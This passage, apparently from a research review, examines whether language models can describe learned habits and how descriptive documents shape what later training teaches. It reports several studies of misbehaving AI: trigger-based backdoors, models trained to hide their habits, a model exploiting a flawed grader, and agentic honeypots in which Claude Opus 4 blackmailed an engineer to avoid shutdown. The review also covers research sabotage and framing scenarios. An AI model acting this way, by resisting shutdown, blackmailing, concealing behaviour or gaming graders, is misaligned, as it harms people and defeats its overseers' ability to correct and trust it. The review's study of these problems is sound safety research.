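They also trained one model separately on risky choices and on insecure code, and found that the two sets of vectors were nearly unrelated. Risk vectors produced accurate self-description on only 18–22% of the questions about code, and code vectors on only 10–11% of the questions about risk. They conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain. The steering account also predicts this, since a vector that makes "risky" more likely has little to do with code security.

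The finding does not rule out a general ability to report on oneself. If the original model already had this ability, fine-tuning would not need to add it, and it would not show up in the added vectors. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the steering result as evidence that the model has such an ability and detects a change in its own activations. A simpler explanation is that one vector makes both the risky choice and the word "risky" more likely, without the model detecting anything. Asking the steered model whether its user is risk-seeking would help distinguish these explanations. If it calls the user risk-seeking too, the vector is probably just making the word more likely.

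### Behavior that depends on a trigger

The account has difficulty explaining backdoors, behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Wang and colleagues trained models to make risky choices when the trigger was present and safe choices otherwise. The models did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. But when asked whether they had such a backdoor, they did worse than the original model, with both adapters and steering vectors. Betley and colleagues had reported better results on this test.

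Surprisingly, adding the same vector with or without the trigger was enough to make the behavior depend on the trigger. Through attention, a model's last token collects information from earlier tokens that match its query. The team suggests that the vector changes this query, so that the last token picks up information from the trigger that happens to favor risk. The behavior disappeared when they restored the original queries, but they call this evidence preliminary. If they are right, a question without the trigger gives the model no information about risk to report.

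The refund rule is similar, because the assistant refunds most returns within 30 days but refuses one type of product. If the owner asks "How do you handle returns?", the answer may well describe the general habit and omit the exception. The question "Do you refund opened headphones?" includes the trigger, but it also suggests an answer.

### Descriptions that drift away from behavior

A model can also describe a behavior less often as the behavior itself grows stronger. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, GPT-4o first learned descriptions of three invented chatbots, one of which, Axolotl, answers in words that begin with vowels. Seven rounds of fine-tuning then gave it examples with a growing share of such words. Up to the second round, the model increasingly named itself Axolotl and described this way of speaking. After that it did both less often, apart from a spike in the fifth round, even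 as it used more words beginning with vowels. The researchers can't tell whether the model was simply forgetting the earlier descriptions.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to reverse the effect by fine-tuning on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the models' replies for harmfulness from 0 to 1 and had the models rate themselves on traits such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. Across 15 models, the harmfulness scores and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79.

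Despite the overall correlation, a developer who relied on self-ratings would have thought the repair worked much better than it did. Training on wrong trivia answers raised average harmfulness from 0.07 to 0.71 and the self-rating to 0.62. Training on correct answers then lowered the self-rating to 0.14, but harmfulness only to 0.43. The harmfulness score runs high because it uses the worst of ten replies to each prompt, but the original models scored 0.07 on the same measure. Harmfulness fell most of the way back in the largest model, to 0.18, but not in the two smaller ones. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the self-ratings could be learned behavior that involves no introspection.

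### Is the answer about this model?

The experiments so far tested whether models can describe a strong habit that fine-tuning has just installed. Ordinary models also have thousands of weaker tendencies from all of their training. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can describe such tendencies, using nine behavioral evaluations and models from six companies. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each school subject. They then asked the model to predict those rates and scored each prediction method by how well its predictions correlated with the measured rates.

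They also changed whom the question was about.

| Information given | The model, about itself | The model, about capable AI agents in general | Other models, about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Other models' measured behavior predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers about itself did. With the exact test questions, a model's answers about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and at 0.25 with the behavior of other models. The other models' average measured rates, which don't depend on asking the model anything, correlated with its behavior at 0.53.

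This would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate the share of measurable variation that is specific to one model as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between its rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.8, the share would be about 0.44. It was about 0.04 on a test of which subjects a model finds hard, and up to about 0.97 on tests of whether agents follow a policy. So there was often plenty to know, and the models' answers mostly missed it. There was a small exception. Even after accounting for the other models' behavior, predictions made with the exact test questions in view had a partial correlation of 0.12 with the model's measured rates. For plain self-reports the figure was 0.04, which is indistinguishable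 from zero.

Where a high rate was harmful, models consistently predicted a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The self-reports of the larger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better than those of smaller models. The improvement was only 0.02, although the uncertainty leaves room for a modest gain.

These results can be reconciled with Betley and colleagues'. The lottery model has one uniform habit and is asked about it directly. Blandfort and Pawar ask how a rate varies over many situations. They suggest that no single run of the network contains such a rate, because it depends on how the model behaves across all those situations. A constant steering vector, by contrast, is present in every run, including the one in which the model answers the question. If they are right, models should be better at describing habits that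 apply everywhere than rules with conditions.

### Training models to report

Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report more accurately. After fine-tuning on the correct weights for half of the characters, the models' reports for the other half correlated with the correct weights at 0.74 and 0.75, up from 0.54 and 0.50. The models also became better at reporting preferences that fine-tuning had not installed.

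Training a model to report its behavior can also change that behavior. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior, the behavior shifted, so the models partly described their earlier selves. The gains in self-description also did not transfer broadly to other kinds of behavior. Guo, Ruis and colleagues are more optimistic in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained models to explain the predictions of similar models, and the explanations often fit the trained model's current behavior better than the behavior of the model it was trained to explain. This happened only while the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's behavior.

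In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known habit, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained one further adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own habit. To avoid teaching a model about itself, they applied this adapter to models it had not been trained on.

Their test set, AuditBench, contains 56 models that have hidden habits and were trained not to admit them. A separate AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. The agent identified the habit 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their habit correctly at least once. Another model had learned 52 habits that all served one aim, scoring well with a flawed grader. It described 16 of them with the adapter and two without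 it, but never stated the aim.

The adapter appears to use information the models already have. In Qwen3-14B, adding one trained vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Without an adapter, models of three sizes described their habits less than 10% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues' scores were much higher, probably partly because their questions named the relevant choice, as in "Do you write secure or insecure code?", while Shenoy and colleagues asked whether the model had any unusual characteristics.

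The adapter's main weakness is its high false positive rate. It often made models without the trained habits report habits from its own training set. It also left out the conditions under which a habit appears. Some of the test models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter could get them to say that they comply with harmful requests, but not to mention the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues expected this because the cipher's name appeared only in user messages, which the models had not learned to predict.

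Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a separate adapter for each model using that model's own training data. They compute the direction of the learned behavior by subtracting the model's average activations on ordinary prompts from its average on its training prompts. The adapter learns to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. This addresses the trigger problem because the adapter supplies information that a question without the trigger would not bring up. A second training term keeps the model describing the behavior instead of performing it, since a model trained to switch into French might otherwise answer in French.

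On eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, this method had an average hit rate of 0.66, against 0.39 for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. It also cut the share of answers that described invented habits from 59% to 29%. But a question counts as a hit if at least one of five answers is right, so if the answers were independent, a model would need to be right only about one time in five to reach 0.66.

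The adapter could be summarizing the training data instead of reporting what the model learned. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested five stages in the training of a model that switches to French after a trigger. Hit rates were at most 0.08 until the model had largely acquired the habit, and above 0.5 afterwards. Because the data stayed the same, this is good evidence that the reports depend on the model. But as with the cipher, the models named the behavior and often invented the condition, for example saying that they switch when a user greets them in Spanish.

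### Using a self-description as a check

When the owner can state a rule, testing the assistant's behavior is better than asking about it. Asking the assistant to refund an opened toaster takes no longer than asking whether it refunds opened toasters, and shows which rule it follows. Self-description is more useful when a situation is hard to set up, or when nobody knows which habit to look for.

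The owner should ask the model the question before and after fine-tuning, and also ask both versions about AI assistants in general. If only the model's answer about itself changes, that is evidence that training changed something about it. The exact wording matters, because models can answer differently about Claude's views and their own, and a model can endorse a code of conduct that it no longer follows. An untrained model's admission of a bad habit is stronger evidence than a denial, because models tend to flatter themselves and almost any assistant would deny the habit. If the model has a reporting adapter, however, even an admission may be made up.

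A model's open-ended report is best treated as a suggestion for what to test. If the assistant says it refuses anything a customer has opened, the owner should test this with the toaster, then a blender and a lamp, because the assistant may have described its behavior correctly but made up the condition.

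## How descriptions learned first change what later examples teach

Testing the assistant with a toaster, or asking it what it does, can reveal a wrong rule only after the model has learned it. The shop's owner could instead try to influence which rule the model learns from last year's chats by training it on the refund memo first. The chats would be the same, but the owner would hope that the model learns something different from them.

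### Four premises

The argument for this order runs as follows:

1. The demonstrations fit several rules.
2. A model that has read about one of those rules favors it over the others.
3. So the model learns that rule, and not one of its rivals, from the same demonstrations.
4. The model then applies the rule in situations that no demonstration covered.

Demonstrations almost certainly fit several rules. The kettle, the lamp and the headphones fit at least three refund policies, and a list of old bird names was enough to give GPT-4.1 a 19th-century persona. Baines and colleagues say training on examples can go wrong because of this ambiguity and because the examples leave out many of the situations a model will encounter. Descriptions are supposed to help with both problems.

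Whether reading about a rule makes a model favor it is less certain. Meinke and Evans found that descriptions shifted models' behavior only slightly, but many of their descriptions contradicted the pattern in the examples. When a description is compatible with every example, the examples don't count against it, so even a slight preference for the described rule could determine which rule the model learns.

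To test whether a description changes what a model learns from later examples, an experimenter has to train two models on the same examples after training only one of them on the description. The last of the four premises is the most demanding to test. The test requires a rule that appears in the documents but that the experimenter deliberately leaves out of the examples.

### Recognizing a chatbot from its replies

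A description can't influence what examples teach unless the model connects the two, and the examples don't mention the description. *Out-of-Context Abduction* tested whether models make this connection, using three chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels, and Albatross answers yes or no, always incorrectly. The researchers wrote five question-and-answer pairs about each chatbot, expanded them to 300, and checked by hand that none demonstrated the behavior. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on the pairs.

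In the first experiment, the prompt contained a conversation in which the assistant had already answered some questions in one chatbot's manner. The last message asked the model for its name and how it behaves. With no example replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. After one or more replies in German, it called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and Axolotl, the next most common name, less than 1% of the time.

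GPT-4o recognized only Pangolin. It called itself Axolotl less often after seeing replies full of vowel-words than after seeing none. GPT-4o mini failed on all three names. The models did better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot. The researchers suggest that "Axolotl" and "Albatross" may be harder to produce because they take more tokens than "Pangolin", but they admit this wouldn't explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behavior more often than the others'.

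The second experiment also used the examples in training. The researchers had a model answer 1,000 questions using words that begin with vowels, then sorted the replies by the share of words that did, from 30–40% up to 90% or more. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds, each on 50 replies from the next group up. The examples did not name or describe Axolotl. A control model went through the same seven rounds but had not been trained on descriptions of any chatbot.

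After four rounds (200 examples), half of the words in the first model's replies began with vowels. The control needed all seven rounds (350 examples) to reach the same share. The first model's advantage is larger than those counts suggest, because it reached that share without training on the replies with the most vowel-words. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

The control is weak because it skipped the first stage of fine-tuning, so the two models differed in more than their knowledge of Axolotl. The researchers noticed that this stage had made replies shorter. A better control would have been trained on descriptions of Pangolin and Albatross but not Axolotl. The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the model learned faster because it had inferred that it was Axolotl. It named itself Axolotl most often after the second round, but its behavior did not pull ahead of the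 control's until the fourth.

### A hidden reward for German

Berglund and colleagues had used the better control in their 2023 study. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-7B on the paraphrased descriptions of their seven chatbots, along with examples from the three extra chatbots. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same data with every description of Pangolin removed. Removing those descriptions changed less than 10% of the data.

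Both copies then went through reinforcement learning. The prompt was in English, addressed the model as Pangolin and asked for a film review. It did not mention German. The reward for a reply y was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × is_german(y),

where the sentiment score runs from 0 to 1 and is_german is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. So an enthusiastic English review could earn at most 1, and any German reply earned at least 10.

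The copy that had never read about Pangolin wrote more and more positive reviews and leveled off at a reward of about 0.95. It never discovered the German bonus. After 500 training steps, the copy that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time and had an average reward of 9.16. German replies account for 8.8 of that, which leaves about 0.36 for sentiment, so this model had largely stopped writing positive reviews. These averages are over 50 runs.

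The description probably mattered so much because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes produces. Suppose, with invented figures, that training samples 10,000 replies. If the model answers in German once in 100,000 replies, there is only about a 10% chance that the sample contains any German replies. If a description has raised the rate to one in 1,000, the sample will contain about ten, and each will get over ten times the reward of the best English review. A description can therefore determine which replies are reinforced even when it is far too weak to change everyday behavior.

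However, the model mostly learned a broader rule than the one described. The descriptions had linked German to Pangolin alone and given the other chatbots other tasks, but after the reinforcement learning, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The rewards also fit this broader rule, "always answer in German". Berglund and colleagues conclude that the descriptions were crucial for finding the bonus and that the model ignored them afterwards. This counts against the third premise, at least for a small 2023 model under a very lopsided reward.

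### One described trait brings out another

Newer experiments come closer to testing the full argument. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) invented three characters with two traits each. They generated 1,000 documents about each character, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They trained a model on this mix, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions with answers that showed only one of the two traits. Then they asked it questions that would bring out the other trait.

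The experiment used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. Training on the documents alone or the examples alone never produced the second trait. After training on both, the models showed it in 23% to 93% of replies, depending on the model and the character. For example, a model trained on documents about Ducky, and then only on examples of explaining science like a playful rubber duck, also urged users to let their friendships drift away.

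Further tests on Qwen3.5-9B showed what else could and couldn't bring the second trait out.

| Character | Trait in the examples | Trait only in the documents | Second trait, after examples of a different first trait | Second trait, when a prompt merely asks for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Favorite animal is the owl | Favorite tree is the acacia | 0% (cat), 9% (eagle) | 56% |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) | 47% |
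| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | 0% (teacher), 4% (Mickey) | 45% |

The low figures after examples of a different trait show that not just any further fine-tuning would have had the same effect. Some of this specificity came from the documents, however. The documents about Acaciawl were meant to convey that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, so a model trained to like eagles was following what it had read.

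Associations could also form in a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After training on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of replies, although no document mentioned both whisky and rubber ducks. The equivalent figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%.

This is good evidence that reading a description can change what the same examples teach. It is also some evidence for the last premise, since the model showed a described trait that no example had shown. But a favorite tree is easier to express than a refund exception, because the model only has to name the tree when asked, while applying the exception means changing a reply that would otherwise have favored the customer.

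It would also help the owner to check the memo for traits it mentions in passing. If one of the training documents is a story about a returns clerk who sticks to the 30-day limit and is rude to people who complain, training on last year's refusals might make the model rude, even though those refusals were polite. Hahm and colleagues cut such a second trait to 0% by first training the model against replies that showed it, but this requires knowing which trait to look for.

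### Why the description goes first

The case for putting descriptions before examples rests largely on a result about learning facts. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned models on statements such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and tested whether they could complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". Their account involves three groups of network components. Fine-tuning stores the link from John Doe to Tokyo in one group. A second group, earlier in the computation, uses the name in the prompt to look up the link, and a third turns "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

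On this account, a model learns to look up and use facts when it is trained on the implications of facts it has already stored. If the implication comes first, the model has nothing to look up and can only memorize the implication as a separate fact. Feng and colleagues tested this by continuing the pretraining of four open models of seven to nine billion parameters on facts and implications in different orders. The models did not learn to infer implications from facts when all the facts came after their implications, but they did when the two were mixed.

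For the shop, the memo corresponds to the fact and the chats to its implications. The parallel is loose because Feng and colleagues studied how a model acquires a general ability, much of which a current model already has from pretraining. *Out-of-Context Abduction* adopted the order on their recommendation without trying the reverse. The evidence is enough to advise against adding the memo last, after the model has already learned some rule from the chats, but it doesn't show that the memo must come before all of them.

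### The argument in odds

A calculation with invented numbers makes it easier to see when the argument should hold. Let D be the rule in the memo. Let R be a rival, that the shop refuses anything opened. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after training:

p(D | data) / p(R | data) = [ p(D) / p(R) ] × ∏ [ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D) / p(yᵢ | xᵢ, R) ],

where each yᵢ is the assistant's reply to case xᵢ. Suppose that reading the memo leaves the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of D.

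The sealed kettle, the late lamp and the opened headphones get the same reply under both rules, so they leave the odds where they were after the memo. But suppose that in a few of the old chats, a new employee refused to refund an opened toaster. Such a refusal is a mistake under D and the expected reply under R. If it happens 10% of the time under D and 90% of the time under R, each refusal is 9 to 1 evidence against the memo.

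| Chats after the memo | Odds, described rule to rival |
|---|---|
| None | 100 to 1 |
| 10,000 ambiguous chats | 100 to 1 |
| The same, plus one refused toaster | 11 to 1 |
| The same, plus two | 1.2 to 1 |
| The same, plus three | 1 to 7.3 |

Three chats out of 10,003 reverse the odds and leave the described rule with a probability of about 12%. Even if a more persuasive memo raised the odds to a million to one in favor of its rule, seven chats refusing a toaster refund would reverse them, because each one divides the odds by nine. A chat that grants the refund shifts the odds just as much in the memo's favor, so adding a few of those would help more than lengthening the memo.

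This result points in the same direction as a large test by Baines and colleagues, in which replacing 2% of the ambiguous examples with contrary ones cut the share of choices that followed the described rules from 90% to 13%. The illustration shows only the direction of the effect, because nobody has measured how strongly a memo or a toaster counts as evidence for a real model. Under Bayes' rule, the odds are the same whether the memo comes first or last, and training on unrelated material should not change them, so the rule cannot account for any effect of order or forgetting.

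Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) nevertheless think about training in nearly these terms. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict what a training example will teach, they ask what sort of character would give that reply to that message. Training on the example then makes the Assistant more like that character. They treat statements about the Assistant as further evidence about the same character, which is how they explain a model that answers in German after only reading that Pangolin does. They are unsure how completely this describes AI assistants.

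### Applying the idea to values

Values are where developers most want descriptions to settle what examples leave open. Thousands of chats in which an assistant politely helps people fit an assistant that cares about those people, but they also fit one that has learned to say whatever earns a good rating. The difference might appear only in a situation the chats never covered. Alignment midtraining is an attempt to decide, before chat training begins, which kind of assistant the model becomes. The model trains on documents that set out the rules or motives it should have, usually mixed with an equal amount of pretraining text. Baines and colleagues credit Li and colleagues with first showing that this can improve how a model behaves in cases absent from its later fine-tuning. Anthropic uses documents about Claude's constitution for the same purpose.

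Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, come closest to providing evidence that reading about AI shapes a model's starting point. They call this starting point the alignment prior, meaning the range of good and bad behavior that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most text about AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's, and the text explained why they avoided the alternative.

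The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with an acceptable option and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers to avoid shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources, but not the 1,503 drawn from textbooks.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
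| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of well-behaved AIs worked much better than removing discussion of badly behaved ones. The drop from 40% to 6% is the most impressive result because the model can't have achieved it by matching a scenario to a document about it. All four models then went through the same chat training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs still made the misaligned choice only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

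Midtraining is practical because the documents can be added late in training. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of base-model training, the finished model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they spread about ten times as many documents through all of pretraining. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four points.

These results support the premise that reading shapes what a model favors, but they are weaker evidence that it changes what later examples teach. The model already made good choices before any chat training, and the safety examples in that training dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language, not with deception or seeking power. So the experiment mainly shows that the effect survived training on something else. The documents also showed AIs making the right decision, so they were partly demonstrations.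 The team's attempt to use the documents to prevent emergent misalignment had negative results, as expected from the odds if harmful examples are contrary evidence rather than ambiguous evidence.

The effect does not always survive later training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose compassion for animals because ordinary training mostly ignores it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that presented concern for animal welfare as something competent institutions and helpful AI systems naturally have, without ever telling the model to care about animals. The model scored 77% on 26 questions about animal welfare, against 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. The comparison is uneven because the documents provided about 5.1 million tokens to learn from and the answers only 0.19 million. The advantage disappeared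 after 5,000 examples of unrelated chat training. None of those examples was evidence against compassion, so this looks like forgetting, which Bayes' rule does not account for. Baines and colleagues also cite an OpenAI test in which midtraining's effects tended to disappear when the model later trained on reasoning.

### Giving bad examples a harmless explanation

The most direct test of whether documents change what a model learns from identical examples uses harmful examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to stop examples of risky advice from making a model broadly misaligned. Before training it on the examples, they taught it a different explanation for the advice. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model and trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents about a special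 "quarantine" mode, marked by that token. The documents explained that AIs may misbehave in this mode so that researchers can study it, but that they behave well everywhere else.

After ordinary chat training, the team fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations in which the assistant gives dangerous financial, medical or sports advice under a system prompt that puts it in quarantine mode. They then tested the model without the token. A control model had the same fine-tuning and the same words in its system prompts, but had not been trained on the documents.

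The control gave risky advice in 49% of its answers to new questions of the same kind, compared with 21% for the model that had read about quarantine mode. On broader tests, misalignment averaged 0.41 for the control and 0.17 for the model that had read the documents. Both models had trained on the same bad advice, so the documents must have changed what the second model learned from it. That model still picked up harmless features of the examples. When the team rewrote the advice in German or Shakespearean English, it kept writing that way outside quarantine mode.

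The method is fragile, however. It did not work reliably in a smaller model (30 billion parameters) and a larger one (550 billion) from the same family. Prompts that resembled the ones used in fine-tuning brought back some of the misbehavior even without the token. The documents were usually sample conversations with a commentary, so the method again mixes description and demonstration. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which uses prompts that request the harmful advice outright, takes far fewer resources because it needs no documents. It left less of the risky advice and about as little broad misalignment, and it preserved the harmless styles better.

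## Anthropic's tests of bare examples, explained examples and documents

O'Brien and colleagues gave their model an explanation for some bad examples before it trained on them. A developer can also put an explanation inside each example. The shop's assistant could turn down a refund with "Sorry, we don't refund opened headphones", or it could add that the shop can't resell something a stranger has worn in their ears. That reason doesn't apply to a toaster, so the longer reply gives the model evidence against the rival policy of refusing anything opened. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues measured how much reasons add to examples, then tried documents about the same values.

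### The misbehavior they wanted to remove

Anthropic's tests grew out of its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, the company's term for harmful acts by a model that uses tools such as email on its own to reach a goal. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time. The people and companies were fictional, and Anthropic had seen no such behavior in real use.

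A test like this is called a honeypot because it tempts the model with an unethical way to reach its goal. Many of the results below are averages over three honeypots, which test for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The team mostly trained Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. Anthropic finished pretraining these models before it published the scenarios, so the published descriptions could not have been in their pretraining data.

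Kutasov and colleagues first tested whether later training had accidentally rewarded the misbehavior or whether it had come from pretraining and survived. When they ran a reduced version of their usual alignment training on a Haiku-sized model, misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off early, which points to pretraining. Most of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chats without tools. They argue that in a situation unlike those chats, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AIs in such stories do. This explanation gets some support from a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, in which Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

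### Declining with and without a reason

To show the model better behavior, the team had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios built like the honeypots, collected replies to them, and kept about 10,000 in which a second model judged that the assistant had resisted the temptation. Training on these cut Sonnet 4's misbehavior rate only from 22% to 15%. Choosing replies with the preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, worked even worse. The team thinks the preference model was poor at judging how an assistant should act in such situations.

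They then collected replies with instructions added to the system prompt, and deleted those instructions before training. The most effective instructions told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, argue openly against rules it finds unjust, and leave final decisions to humans. Replies written this way contained more ethical reasoning, and training on them cut misbehavior to about 3%.

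| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehavior, average of three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| The same scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

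Dataset size doesn't explain the gap between 15% and 3%. The team repeated some of the measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 conversations and got similar results.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Both datasets demonstrate good behavior through the assistant's replies, so comparing them shows what reasons add to demonstrations but does not test description alone. The explained replies do contain a little description, because they name the considerations that decided each case.

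The comparison also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of explanations. The ordinary replies included some reasons. In one, an AI that assesses damaged ship propellers reads emails suggesting that it sabotage a rival system, and it declines because sabotage would compromise its integrity. The added instructions also changed more than the reasoning. In a reply written under them, the assistant plans to document the situation, object to the company's flawed comparison of two systems, and go through proper channels. A model trained on such replies learns what to do instead of the unethical act as well as why the act is wrong. That alternative may account for much of the drop to 3%, just as a refund memo probably works better if it tells the assistant to offer a repair.

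Another variant resembles inoculation prompting in reverse. The team put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved replies and kept it there during training, which lowered misbehavior further. Because the prompt calls for the opposite behavior, training presumably has to change the weights more to produce those replies.

### Advice to somebody else

A model trained on near-copies of a test may learn to behave well only in scenarios that look like the test. That seems to have happened here, because the models trained on near-copies did not improve on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior. Anthropic had also used such scenarios to train two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was well under 1%, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. This comparison is only supporting evidence,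 because the two models differ in other ways.

The team wanted training data that looked nothing like the tests, and the best they found was a set of chats they call "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The limit was set after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but recent attacks have moved faster than staff can approve countermeasures. The assistant declines to pick a number and says the decision belongs to people who know the grid. It suggests allowing quick automated action where the effects are small and easy to reverse, but requiring human approval for anything that could cause a serious outage.

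The team produced the chats in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a hard problem that has fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude revise the prompt, for example by removing background that a real user wouldn't bother to give.
5. Collect a reply under a temporary system prompt that encourages answers in line with the constitution.
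6. Have Claude read the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the reply to fit that section as closely as possible.

Three million tokens of this data did as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies, making it about 28 times as efficient. The model trained on it also did best on the broader assessment. The strongest result in the work is that a model trained to advise people in a chat behaved better when it had tools, a goal of its own and nobody to advise.

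The team then left out individual steps. Without the prompt revision in step 4, misbehavior was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite in step 6, it was 19%, barely better than with no training.

This ablation shows how much the quality of the replies matters, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of reasons. The replies from step 5 were written under a prompt encouraging the constitution's values. A similar prompting method had cut misbehavior to 3% on the near-copies, but it had almost no effect with the advice chats. The rewrite may have added reasons, but it may also have changed the advice or removed some carelessness. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the team would have to rewrite the replies, then delete the reasons and leave the advice unchanged.

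The advice chats also mix description and demonstration. They demonstrate how to advise someone, but the advice itself is largely a description of how a person in a difficult position should act. The honeypots then test whether the model follows its own advice. For the shop, the equivalent would be training the assistant on chats in which it advises other shopkeepers about their returns policies, then testing whether it handles its own returns well.

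### Are the reasons doing the work?

Before training on the advice data, the model called blackmail "an ethical gray area" in a typical blackmailing reply and went ahead for the sake of its goal. After training, it wrote out five options, rejected blackmail and gossip about the affair, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. The training may have helped by changing the model's values or by teaching it to write out an ethical argument, which then steers the rest of the reply. Requiring the trained model to act without writing any explanation would help distinguish these possibilities.

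A much smaller experiment shows that the second mechanism can have a strong effect. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on math solutions with the final answer in a box. They wanted the model to box its answers to every kind of question, and tested it on requests such as gift advice.

| Training replies | Non-math answers in a box |
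|---|---|
| Boxed solutions only | 10.3% |
| Boxed solutions that begin "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| The same, but the boxed answer doesn't count toward the loss | 97.4% |
| Boxed solutions that begin with an unrelated sentence | 62.5% |

In the third row, training never directly rewarded the box. The model learned to write the sentence and then followed it. It still boxed its answers when the sentence appeared at varying places in the training replies. The added sentence states the policy and doesn't really give a reason for it, so in this report's terms it is a description placed inside a demonstration.

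The unrelated sentence said only that the question came from a larger set of problems, so it should not have helped, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for why it did. The rate ranged from 21.5% to 62.5% across the filler sentences they tried, so some of the benefit of an explained example may not depend on the explanation's content. Anthropic's comparison did not include a similar filler sentence.

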